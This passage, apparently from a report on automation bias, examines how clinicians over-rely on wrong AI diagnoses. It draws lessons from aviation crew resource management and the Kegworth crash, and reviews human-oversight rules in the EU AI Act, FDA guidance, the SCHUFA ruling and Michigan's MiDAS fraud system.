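| Right diagnosis among up to three submitted | 62.3% | 74.6% | Unlikely (p = 0.01) |
| Right diagnosis submitted first | 47.8% | 57.0% | Possibly (p = 0.08) |
| First diagnosis matched the assistant's, when the assistant was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% | Possibly (p = 0.09) |

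The last row is the most informative about over-reliance. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, close to the figures for the nurses and the eardrum photographs. But doctors who had not seen the suggestion gave that same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. On these estimates, seeing the suggestion accounts for about 17 of the 56 percentage points, though the uncertainty range includes both no effect and a much larger one.

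Part of the overlap may arise because the assistant's only input was the conversation, which the doctor steered. If a doctor wrongly suspects a heart problem and asks mainly about the heart, the assistant will receive mainly evidence about the heart and may well reach the same wrong answer. A doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation would be relying on an answer that the doctor's own questions had influenced.

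Even with this possible over-reliance, the doctors were more likely to include the right diagnosis when they had the assistant, though their consultations took 10.7% longer on average. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose difficult cases and told the doctors in both conditions not to use any other diagnostic aids, whereas a family doctor can normally look things up. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

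*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported a favourable result. Of the 87 that compared people working with and without AI, 76 were favourable. The review counted different kinds of success together, including speed and user acceptance, and relatively few of the studies examined patient outcomes.

These results don't rule out frequent over-reliance. Like Doctor A in the earlier example of the 200 scans, clinicians can become more accurate overall while giving up many of their own correct diagnoses when the AI is wrong.

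### From experiments to practice

Researchers studying how people respond to wrong advice have to show them a lot of it. In Qazi's trial, 22 physicians each received three flawed recommendations, which gave the researchers 66 chances to observe a response to an error. With a system that was wrong 1% of the time, they would have needed 6,600 diagnoses to get as many. Wrong suggestions therefore made up about half of the advice in the nurses' experiment and in one group of Qazi's trial, 24% of the mammogram suggestions, and 14% of the eardrum suggestions.

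This probably means the acceptance rates underestimate how often clinicians would accept a wrong diagnosis from a more reliable system. A doctor whose system has been right for months lacks the reason to check, and the practice at checking, that frequent errors provide. By the rule in the previous section, it may even be sensible for her to check less. However, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the AutoCAMS students more likely to accept a false one. None of the clinical experiments described here tested a system with an error rate of 1% or 2%, so the effect remains a guess.

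Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. A researcher can write a false diagnosis that contradicts the facts of the case, which an attentive doctor can notice. Real errors tend to occur where the evidence is ambiguous, as the shared mistakes in the Spanish consultations suggest. That would make them harder to catch, but fewer of the resulting misdiagnoses could be blamed on the AI, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without it.

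Written cases leave out much of the information doctors use. The breathless woman's pallor and black stools, for example, were in none of her files, but a doctor at her bedside could have noticed them whatever the AI-generated summary contained. In practice, doctors can also order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day. Choudhury and colleagues report that intensive-care clinicians in a study by Sivaraman and colleagues often accepted part of an AI recommendation, rejected another part or put off acting. An experiment that only lets clinicians accept or reject a recommendation records such responses as one or the other.

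But vignette studies also lack some of the conditions that encourage over-reliance. Participants in Qazi's trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no other patients waiting. In the eardrum experiment, people had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians defer to the AI more when they see its suggestion first. It isn't clear whether clinicians on a ward would accept wrong diagnoses more or less often.

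The age of the AI systems matters less than it might seem, because most of these experiments measured how people respond to a given error, and two of them involved no AI at all. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, which wrote the advice in Qazi's trial and, with a smaller version, powered the assistant in the Spanish consultations. An old model's error rate is a poor guide to a new one's, and the kind of error could change too. If newer models no longer make crude mistakes, the mistakes that doctors still meet may be the most convincing ones.

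Clinical evidence is scarce because a study must establish the software's diagnosis, the clinician's response and the patient's actual condition. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, are an exception because ECG machines have long printed a diagnosis alongside the trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that the software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants or drugs to control the rhythm.

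A quarter is well below the roughly half found in the experiments with nurses and eardrum photographs. But the technology and the task were different, and a doctor can check an ECG by looking at a single sheet of paper, so the gap does not show that doctors are twice as careful with real patients. Still, some of those patients, like the woman in the emergency department, took anticoagulants for a condition they did not have.

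To estimate how many patients wrong AI diagnoses would harm, a hospital would need to know its system's error rate and how its doctors respond to the system. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 diagnoses a year and gets 5% of them wrong, and that doctors respond as they did in the Spanish consultations. Doctors would agree with about 279 of the 500 wrong diagnoses. They would have made about 194 of those errors without the system, so the system would add the other 85. With an error rate of 1%, it would add 17, provided that doctors remained as watchful. The hospital would also have to count the mistakes that the system prevented, but it will rarely find these in its records, because doctors who change their minds after reading a correct suggestion seldom write down what they thought first.

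## Crew resource management as a check on machine diagnoses

A doctor may accept a wrong AI diagnosis without checking it, so an obvious safeguard is to have a second person check it. Airlines, which have the longest experience with this approach, train pilots in crew resource management (CRM). This means using every person and source of information available to the crew, including a colleague's doubts. Designers developed CRM to catch human errors, and it is less clear how well it catches a machine's.

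### From the lone captain to the crew

*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes early airline captains as working largely on their own. As aircraft became more complex, airlines added crew members, but each still concentrated on individual tasks. By the 1970s, jet engines and better instruments had made mechanical failures so rare that most accidents came from crew mistakes. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in Florida while its crew was preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear indicator, and in 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon. A simulator study published by Ruffell Smith in 1979 suggested that a crew's performance depended partly on how its captain led and communicated.

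Many airline pilots had come from the military, where they had learned not to question orders. The first CRM courses, in the 1980s, therefore tried to make captains less authoritarian and first officers more assertive. *Team Training in High-risk Contexts*, a chapter of a US government review, explains that many of these courses borrowed from a management programme and taught general ideas about teamwork. Not all pilots accepted the courses. After a NASA conference in 1986, trainers moved towards specific behaviours that instructors could observe, and airline crews now practise these in flight simulators alongside technical skills.

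Crew resource management practices divide the work so that someone is free to notice mistakes. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and the captain may take either role. With many checklists, one pilot reads out an item (the challenge) and the other answers with what they have found or done (the response). Pilots also repeat instructions back so that the sender can check that they heard them correctly.

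Before taking an important action, a pilot states the intention, the other pilot checks it, and both watch the result. Shively and colleagues call this "verbalize, verify, monitor". It matters especially when a crew shuts down an engine, because the controls for the two engines sit side by side and choosing the wrong one can leave the aircraft with no power. The pilot typically puts a hand on the control and names the engine, but moves the control only after the other pilot has looked and agreed.

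CRM also teaches junior crew members to raise concerns without being asked, and captains to consider "what is right, not who is right". Crews learn to expect errors and look for them. Earlier generations of pilots tended to play down their mistakes because admitting them carried a professional penalty. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) says that this monitoring and cross-checking can be the last line of defence against an accident.

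### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered and a smell of burning reached the cockpit, but no fire warning came on. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) is the official account.

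The captain took manual control and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le ... it's the right one," the first officer answered. The captain told him to throttle it back, without naming an engine. Only about 19 seconds after the vibration began, the first officer closed the throttle of the right engine, which was working normally.

The shuddering and noise then stopped. Trimble explains that the pilots had also disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and that this probably allowed the damaged left engine to settle. The pilots understandably thought they had found the faulty engine. About two minutes after the first vibration, they shut the right engine down completely. The smell of burning then cleared, which finally convinced the captain.

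Evidence against the diagnosis was available throughout. The left engine's vibration gauge had reached its maximum within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot remembered seeing it. The captain rarely looked at these gauges because he believed they were unreliable, as older types had been. In the cabin, three attendants and many passengers had seen fire or sparks from the left engine. When the captain announced that he had shut down the right one, many of these passengers were puzzled, but none told the cabin crew. The three attendants later said they had not heard him mention the right engine.

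About seven minutes after the vibration began, the captain began to review the evidence. "Now what indications did we actually get," he asked, but air traffic control interrupted with new instructions and he never resumed the review. The left engine lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport, and the first officer could not restart the right engine in time. The aircraft hit the embankment of the M1 motorway near Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

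The pilots made the misdiagnosis themselves. No automated system indicated that the right engine had failed, and Trimble found no evidence that the instruments had displayed wrong readings. He attributes the error to how quickly the pilots reacted. Their training and the operations manual both required them to evaluate all the evidence before shutting down an engine.

However, the captain acted on a second-hand diagnosis. Trimble thinks the captain probably accepted the first officer's judgement because he believed it rested on clear instrument readings. The first officer could not later remember what he had seen. An emergency doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" in an AI-generated summary is in much the same position, with a conclusion but not the observations behind it.

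A routine confirmation of the engine might not have saved the flight. If the first officer had put his hand on the right throttle and said "right engine", the captain might well have agreed, because they had just discussed that engine. This check catches a pilot reaching for the wrong lever, but the pilots had chosen the wrong engine before anyone touched one. They needed to compare the instruments for both engines, ideally aloud, before deciding.

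Two other crews correctly identified the damaged engine in June 1989, when fan blades broke in the same way on two more 737-400s. The captain of one, operated by Dan-Air, thought all the other engine instruments looked alike and relied entirely on the high reading on one vibration gauge. The other crew, from British Midland, saw high vibration and an unsteady fan speed on the right engine, reduced its power to idle and landed safely. This was five months after Kegworth, so both crews may have known to look at the vibration gauges. Two cases can't show how much that knowledge helped, but they show that pilots could identify the damaged engine on the same type of aircraft.

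Trimble called for more automation as well as better training. He recommended an alert to draw attention to a vibration gauge at its maximum, and thought the pilots would probably not have made their mistake if the aircraft had had one. Such an alert leaves the diagnosis to the crew, unlike an aid that only names the faulty engine.

### What evaluations of CRM training show

Evaluations of CRM are most favourable on the outcomes that are easiest to measure. *Team Training in High-risk Contexts* reports that trained crews had better attitudes to safety and teamwork and knew more about its principles. They also communicated and coordinated better in simulators. These gains extended beyond pilots to maintenance teams, dispatchers and air traffic controllers.

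But the chapter acknowledges that researchers had not shown that the training affects the number of accidents caused by human error. Such accidents are too rare to be a useful measure. If untrained crews had ten accidents in ten million flights and trained crews had five in another ten million, training might have halved the risk, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The US aviation regulator also requires all commercial airlines to teach CRM, so American researchers have no untrained airline for comparison.

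The chapter concludes that each piece of evidence is open to dispute but that together they suggest CRM makes flying safer. This seems fair, especially as poor teamwork clearly contributed to the accidents that prompted the training. But the evidence doesn't establish that CRM is a good way to catch wrong diagnoses, because researchers have mostly measured knowledge of teamwork, behaviour in simulators, instructors' ratings and safety culture. A crew that misidentified the faulty engine could still do well on several of these measures if its members communicated clearly and politely.

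### Two people with one fallible aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces over-reliance on a machine. They reused the computer task from Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid. In that task, the gauges and map were always right, but the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 crews of two.

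In the two-person crews, one student acted as pilot, steering and pressing all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both they were responsible for monitoring.

The experiment also tested three kinds of instruction and a screen prompt. One group was told it could check the aid's directives, and a second was told it must. A third was also told it must check them, and was given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

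Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. Skitka gives these averages for the three kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Participants could check | 3.84 |
| Participants must check | 3.31 |
| Participants must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

The order to check did not reliably help by itself, since the drop from 3.84 to 3.31 wrong directives followed could be chance. Adding the explanation reliably reduced the share of wrong directives that people followed, from 64% to 43%. The explanation also covered omissions but had no effect on them. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, whatever their instructions.

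This difference between the errors makes sense. With a directive, people know when to check and which gauge to look at, so anyone who remembers the lesson can apply it then. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts a check, so people have to keep watching the gauges while doing everything else.

The result for crews is surprising because a second person who checks independently should help a great deal. Across all the conditions, participants followed 54% of the wrong directives. If each member of a crew had missed that share independently, both would have missed only 29%, and the crew would have followed about 1.8 of the six wrong directives instead of 3.25. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such an improvement, but it could easily have missed a smaller one, such as half a directive per crew.

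Students doing a computer task are a poor substitute for an airline crew, so Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues ran a parallel study with professional pilots, published in 2001. They found no benefit from having a crew or from training about the errors. The finding about crews is less secure than the one about training because, as Skitka notes, no pilots flew the simulation alone. The study shows that professional crews still make these errors, but not how many more a single pilot would have made.

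The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The student experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, because even the best-instructed students followed more than two of the six wrong directives. But explaining the errors cut commission errors by a third, so the conclusion goes too far if it means that training never helps. The pilots' result is a reason not to expect the same gain among professionals, who may have less to learn from a short lesson because CRM and their own experience have already taught them to cross-check.

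### Why a second person may add little

Two crew members who read the same alert do not start with independent opinions. If the aid shows that a gauge is in the red zone, both have the same reason to believe it before either has checked the gauge. As in the earlier calculation of a deferential doctor's check, a second opinion is much less useful once the person giving it has begun to follow the machine.

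Each person may also leave the checking to the other. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched for brief flashes on a screen and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. A doctor who knows a pharmacist will review the prescription may look less closely at the scan, while the pharmacist assumes the doctor has examined it.

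Crew members can leave work to a machine as they would to a colleague. In Skitka's earlier experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students may have reported this feeling to explain errors they had noticed. But if people do treat an aid this way, each member of a two-person crew might leave the checking to the other person or to the machine.

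The student experiment did not test CRM itself, however. The crews had a second person but, as far as Skitka describes, no procedure that made the pilot wait for the co-pilot. A pilot could follow a wrong directive while the co-pilot was still working on a multiplication problem. CRM would have required the co-pilot to read out the relevant gauge before the pilot pressed a button. Because the second person did not help, the experiment is good evidence against simply adding a reviewer, but weaker evidence against requiring someone to check before anyone acts.

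Another of Skitka's studies gives some reason to think that reading the evidence aloud could work, because people weighed two conflicting sources sensibly when they had both in front of them. She asked 70 students to imagine a flight computer reporting a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each made 18 choices, with the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied across the choices. Most followed whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no overall preference for the computer.

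This setting made good judgement easy because the students had no aircraft to fly and had been told exactly how far to trust each source, which a doctor seldom knows. Skitka took the result as evidence that people follow wrong directives more because they don't look at other information than because they look at it and discount it. Most of the AutoCAMS errors fit that explanation too. Reading the evidence aloud would at least ensure that both people had the contradictory information, although they could still misread an ambiguous scan.

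### Machines as members of the crew

Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to automated systems. They argue that designers and airlines should treat these systems as teammates because the systems can now suggest actions and monitor a pilot's work. The two main parts of their proposal are two-way communication and working agreements.

Two-way communication would let the human and the machine question each other and share information that only one of them has. For example, a pilot choosing where to land with a sick passenger may have more information about the hospitals near each airport than the computer has. The computer should show its confidence and let the pilot examine its reasoning. In the emergency-department example, the doctor could have entered the black stools and the system could have shown its 0.71.

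Working agreements set out in advance who does what, and under which conditions. A system might be allowed to follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, and then have to ask a human to confirm the next step. A hospital could adapt this to diagnosis by letting a system report on sharp scans but requiring a radiologist to read any blurred scan before the result reaches a doctor. Such an agreement depends on the system detecting blur, so it would not help with errors on scans that look clear.

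The proposal also covers the other CRM practices. A machine could take part in briefings, compare its own suggestion with a pilot's, and warn the crew when the current plan no longer makes sense. It would also monitor the pilots, possibly through their heart rate and eye movements. Shively and colleagues acknowledge unsolved problems, such as how a machine should get the attention of someone who is ignoring it, as a colleague might with a touch on the shoulder. They describe a programme for design and research but report no test of whether it reduces errors.

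In medicine, an issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly treats AI as a member of the diagnostic team, alongside the patient and the clinician, rather than as a tool the clinician uses. It describes a fictional 72-year-old woman whose smart watch has warned her three times in a month of an abnormal heart rhythm. She feels well and does not trust the watch to diagnose heart problems, so she tells nobody until her yearly check-up. An electrocardiogram at that visit is normal, but her sister has atrial fibrillation.

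The case shows why calling AI a team member can be useful. An irregular rhythm that comes and goes may not appear on one short recording, so the alerts give the clinician information they would otherwise lack. A good team would look for better evidence before accepting or dismissing the watch's diagnosis, perhaps by recording her heart for longer.

But AHRQ also credits AI with understanding, reasoning and collaborating, which may encourage people to expect from it what they expect from a human colleague. A colleague can notice that a patient looks pale, and shares responsibility if the diagnosis is wrong. The AI system in the emergency department could do neither. AHRQ acknowledges that clinicians and patients still need a clear account of their own responsibilities when AI is involved. Without one, calling AI a "teammate" could make it easier for each person to assume that somebody else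 has checked.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, was more cautious about borrowing methods from human teams. It found that training improves teams of people, but that researchers had yet to establish whether the same methods work when one member is an AI system. It listed as one obstacle that such systems could not fully understand ordinary language. LLMs have since greatly reduced that problem, but a system that converses well may still be a poor teammate, and its fluent answers could lead people to overestimate it.

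The committee recommended practising with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that a team learns to cope when the system fails. The AutoCAMS experiments support this but suggest that the failures need to vary, since students who had seen the aid miss faults later accepted its false diagnosis. A simulated ward could include a wrong diagnosis, a missed finding and a correct but surprising diagnosis, so that trainees also practise accepting good advice.

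### What carries over to an AI's diagnosis

The practices that carry over most easily are those between people, because they don't require changes to the machine. Before ordering a drug that could cause fatal bleeding, a doctor could tell a colleague the diagnosis, its source and what evidence he has seen himself. "I got the clot diagnosis from the summary, and I haven't opened the scan" gives a nurse or pharmacist an obvious reason to object. The nurse in the emergency-department example had no such warning.

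Speaking up also applies in hospitals, and may matter more when the diagnosis comes from a machine. The nurse could see the woman's pallor and might have heard about the black stools. The passengers at Kegworth had similarly seen fire on the left and heard the captain talk about the right engine, but they may have assumed that the pilots knew better. A nurse could easily assume the same about a doctor with an AI system, so a hospital would have to tell staff that bedside observations are welcome even when they seem to contradict the computer.

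Delaying an action until a second person has looked at the raw evidence also transfers from aviation in principle, but it takes two people's time. The delay is practical for airlines because crews seldom shut down engines. Emergency departments make diagnoses far more often, and staff who had to confirm every one would probably start agreeing out of habit. The practice suits the few decisions where an error would do severe harm and the second person can examine the evidence quickly.

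Repeating back works poorly as a check on AI diagnoses because it catches errors in transmission, as when a pilot hears the wrong altitude. A doctor who repeats an AI system's wrong diagnosis word for word confirms only that he read it correctly. Having an LLM repeat the diagnosis to him doesn't test whether it is right either.

A machine also lacks many of the signs people use to judge a colleague. The first officer at Kegworth began to say "left" before he said "right", and a captain with more time might have asked why. Over several flights, a pilot can learn how reliable a colleague is and how they sound when unsure. The wording of the AI-generated summary gave the emergency doctor no such clue. Designers can display the probability, but users have to know that it is accurate and remember to look at it.

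CRM helps junior crew members overcome their fear of challenging the captain. Shively and colleagues point out that a machine has no such fear, so the difficulty is getting people to listen to it appropriately. When the machine's diagnosis is wrong, however, the problem is that people accept it too readily. A junior doctor might then need the courage to challenge a diagnosis that a senior colleague has already accepted, and ordinary CRM assertiveness training could well help.

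Challenging the AI system is more promising than repeating its answer, but it is largely untested as a routine for clinicians. A doctor who asks "Are you sure?" may get the same error in different words. A specific question, such as "Which findings do not fit a clot?", could reveal the low haemoglobin if the system has access to that result. Asking an LLM to check each claim separately helped in Liu and Gao's security experiment, but an LLM given only another machine's verdict has no evidence to check it against.

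None of the experiments described here combined a wrong AI diagnosis with a full CRM procedure. A fair test would compare clinicians working alone, pairs given no procedure, and pairs required to state the source of the diagnosis and read out the contrary evidence before treating the patient. It would also need enough correct AI diagnoses to show whether the procedure made people reject good advice or delay urgent treatment.

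## Human oversight in law and in practice

Lawmakers have mostly tried to guard against wrong findings by automated systems through human oversight, in which a person can review, overrule or stop the system. The rules let that person reject a diagnosis, but they do not require anyone to look at the raw evidence before acting on it.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring people's creditworthiness (Annex III). Others are high-risk because they belong to products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices (Annex I). Software that analyzes CT scans will generally be high-risk, while an LLM that explains why a server crashed usually won't be.

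Article 14, on human oversight, mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital) to carry out, or do both.

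The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
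- (e) intervene in its operation or halt it safely, for example with a stop button.

The doctor who ordered the anticoagulant could already ignore the summary, as (d) requires. A stop button would not have helped, because the system had finished its work before he read the diagnosis. Points (a) and (c) are more useful. A provider could reasonably conclude that a doctor cannot interpret "pulmonary embolism" correctly without the 0.71 probability or a warning about the blur. But Article 14 mentions neither probabilities nor image quality, so another provider could conclude that a note in the manual was enough.

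Point (b) is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but it requires only that people can stay aware of it. The AutoCAMS students knew that their aid could be wrong, and many still followed its false diagnosis. A fuller explanation of the errors did help in Skitka's experiment with crews, so a provider that gave one might reduce over-reliance, though a single line of warning text probably would not.

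*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, argues that this awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the law divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. It also argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider that describes automation bias in its training material still has no control over how many patients are waiting.

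Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could include time, but the article does not specify how much.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply to medical diagnoses, so a hospital can comply with Article 14 while one doctor acts alone on an AI-generated summary.

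### Later start dates and a possible exit for medicine

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but EU lawmakers postponed them in July of that year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets these dates:

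| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a scan reader in 2030 that was not designed to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

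The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that the people using their AI systems knew enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support that knowledge, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. In civil aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under aviation law. An engineer who receives a fault message from a turbine may therefore have similar or weaker protection under a different law, depending on what the Commission writes.

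The same could happen to medical devices. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that human oversight would then be one of the duties that no longer apply directly. Its members test products for a living, so they have an interest in keeping the rules, but its description of the legal effect matches what happened to machinery.

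On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate AI requirements for medical devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to write AI rules adapted to medicine instead, and wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This approach could be an improvement if it covered working conditions in hospitals, which Article 14 hardly addresses. Even without a new law, the Commission can limit Article 14 for products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well, and it must specify those cases by August 2027.

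### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the problem when it decides which software to regulate. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as test results and reports, and must support a health professional's decision. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

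In the latest version of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, the FDA (2026) recommends how developers can meet the fourth criterion. They should state the software's purpose and required inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and report how well it performed. The output should also give the professional information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. This last recommendation is the most relevant to the emergency-department example, because a doctor who knew the images were blurred would have had a specific reason to open them.

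A doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, in the FDA's sense, without verifying that the recommendation is correct. A doctor who reads that an algorithm learned from 50,000 scans and was right about 94% of them knows something about the basis for its recommendation but still does not know whether this patient has a clot. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers for both general and patient-specific information, but the general kind is much easier to supply. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis, but it does not ask anyone to measure whether they do. The guidance is also non-binding, so developers can meet the legal criterion in other ways.

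The FDA excludes software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases when action is urgent. The experiment with nurses found no clear effect of a time limit, but the exclusion still makes sense because of the lack of time for review.

The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its general approach. The FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. A decision about a suspected lung clot in a breathless patient presumably does. The system that read the woman's scan would be a device in any case, because it analysed an image. The LLM that rewrote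 its output as two lines might have qualified for the exemption in an unhurried clinic, but probably not in an emergency department.

One part of the 2026 guidance could make unexplained summaries more common. Software that gives a single specific diagnosis, rather than a list of options, normally fails the third criterion. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the software may misjudge how probable the alternatives are. If it wrongly rules out a bleeding ulcer, the doctor will see one diagnosis and no alternative to investigate.

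Classifying software as a device gives the FDA more power to examine it, but places no duty on doctors and gives them no extra time. The agency regulates products and leaves medical practice largely to the states and the profession.

### SCHUFA and the decision made upstream

A person can formally make a decision that a machine's output has already determined. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret.

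The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

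The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not made the final decision. Automated decisions of this kind are lawful only under exceptions such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. If the exception is consent or a contract, the person must also be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

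The judgment is about credit and does not establish that a company selling diagnostic AI makes decisions about patients. Its reasoning could extend to medicine, though, since a diagnosis can affect someone at least as much as a refused loan. If doctors at a hospital almost always treated whatever condition an AI system named, a patient could argue that the system had in effect made the decision, even if a doctor signed the order.

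Such a patient would have trouble proving it. The Court gave no threshold for "draws strongly", and frequent agreement with a system does not prove reliance on it. Better evidence would come from cases in which the system was wrong and the raw evidence contradicted it. If the doctors followed the system in those cases too, their signatures provided little protection.

### Michigan's fraud findings

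Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency for a time removed the human decision altogether. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a computer system for detecting dishonest unemployment claims. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described how the system worked. The court was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so it took the facts as the claimants had alleged them.

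MiDAS compared claimants' records with wage reports from their employers. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud without a staff member looking at the case. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

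Some discrepancies arose because the system averaged earnings over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. The system spreads her pay evenly at $600 a week, which makes it look as if she hid earnings while claiming benefits. The total is accurate but the weekly figures are wrong, and a clerk with her payslips could have found the mistake in minutes.

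The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the cases from the system's first 22 months. It published these results in 2017:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Roughly 44,000 fraud findings were reversed, about 70% of the total. A reversal may mean only that the agency lacked enough evidence, not that the claimant was honest, but insufficient evidence is itself a reason not to accuse someone of fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

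Human involvement seems to have helped, but the figures can't show by how much, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random and the cases that reached a person may have differed from the start. "Some human involvement" can also mean anything from a proper investigation to a single click. Even so, if staff had compared each accusation with the weekly pay, nearly half of their findings probably would not have failed on review.

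### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight rules should lead us to expect cases like the one in the second row of the table. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials remained free to overrule it, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assumed that people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule a machine, the machine is often right.

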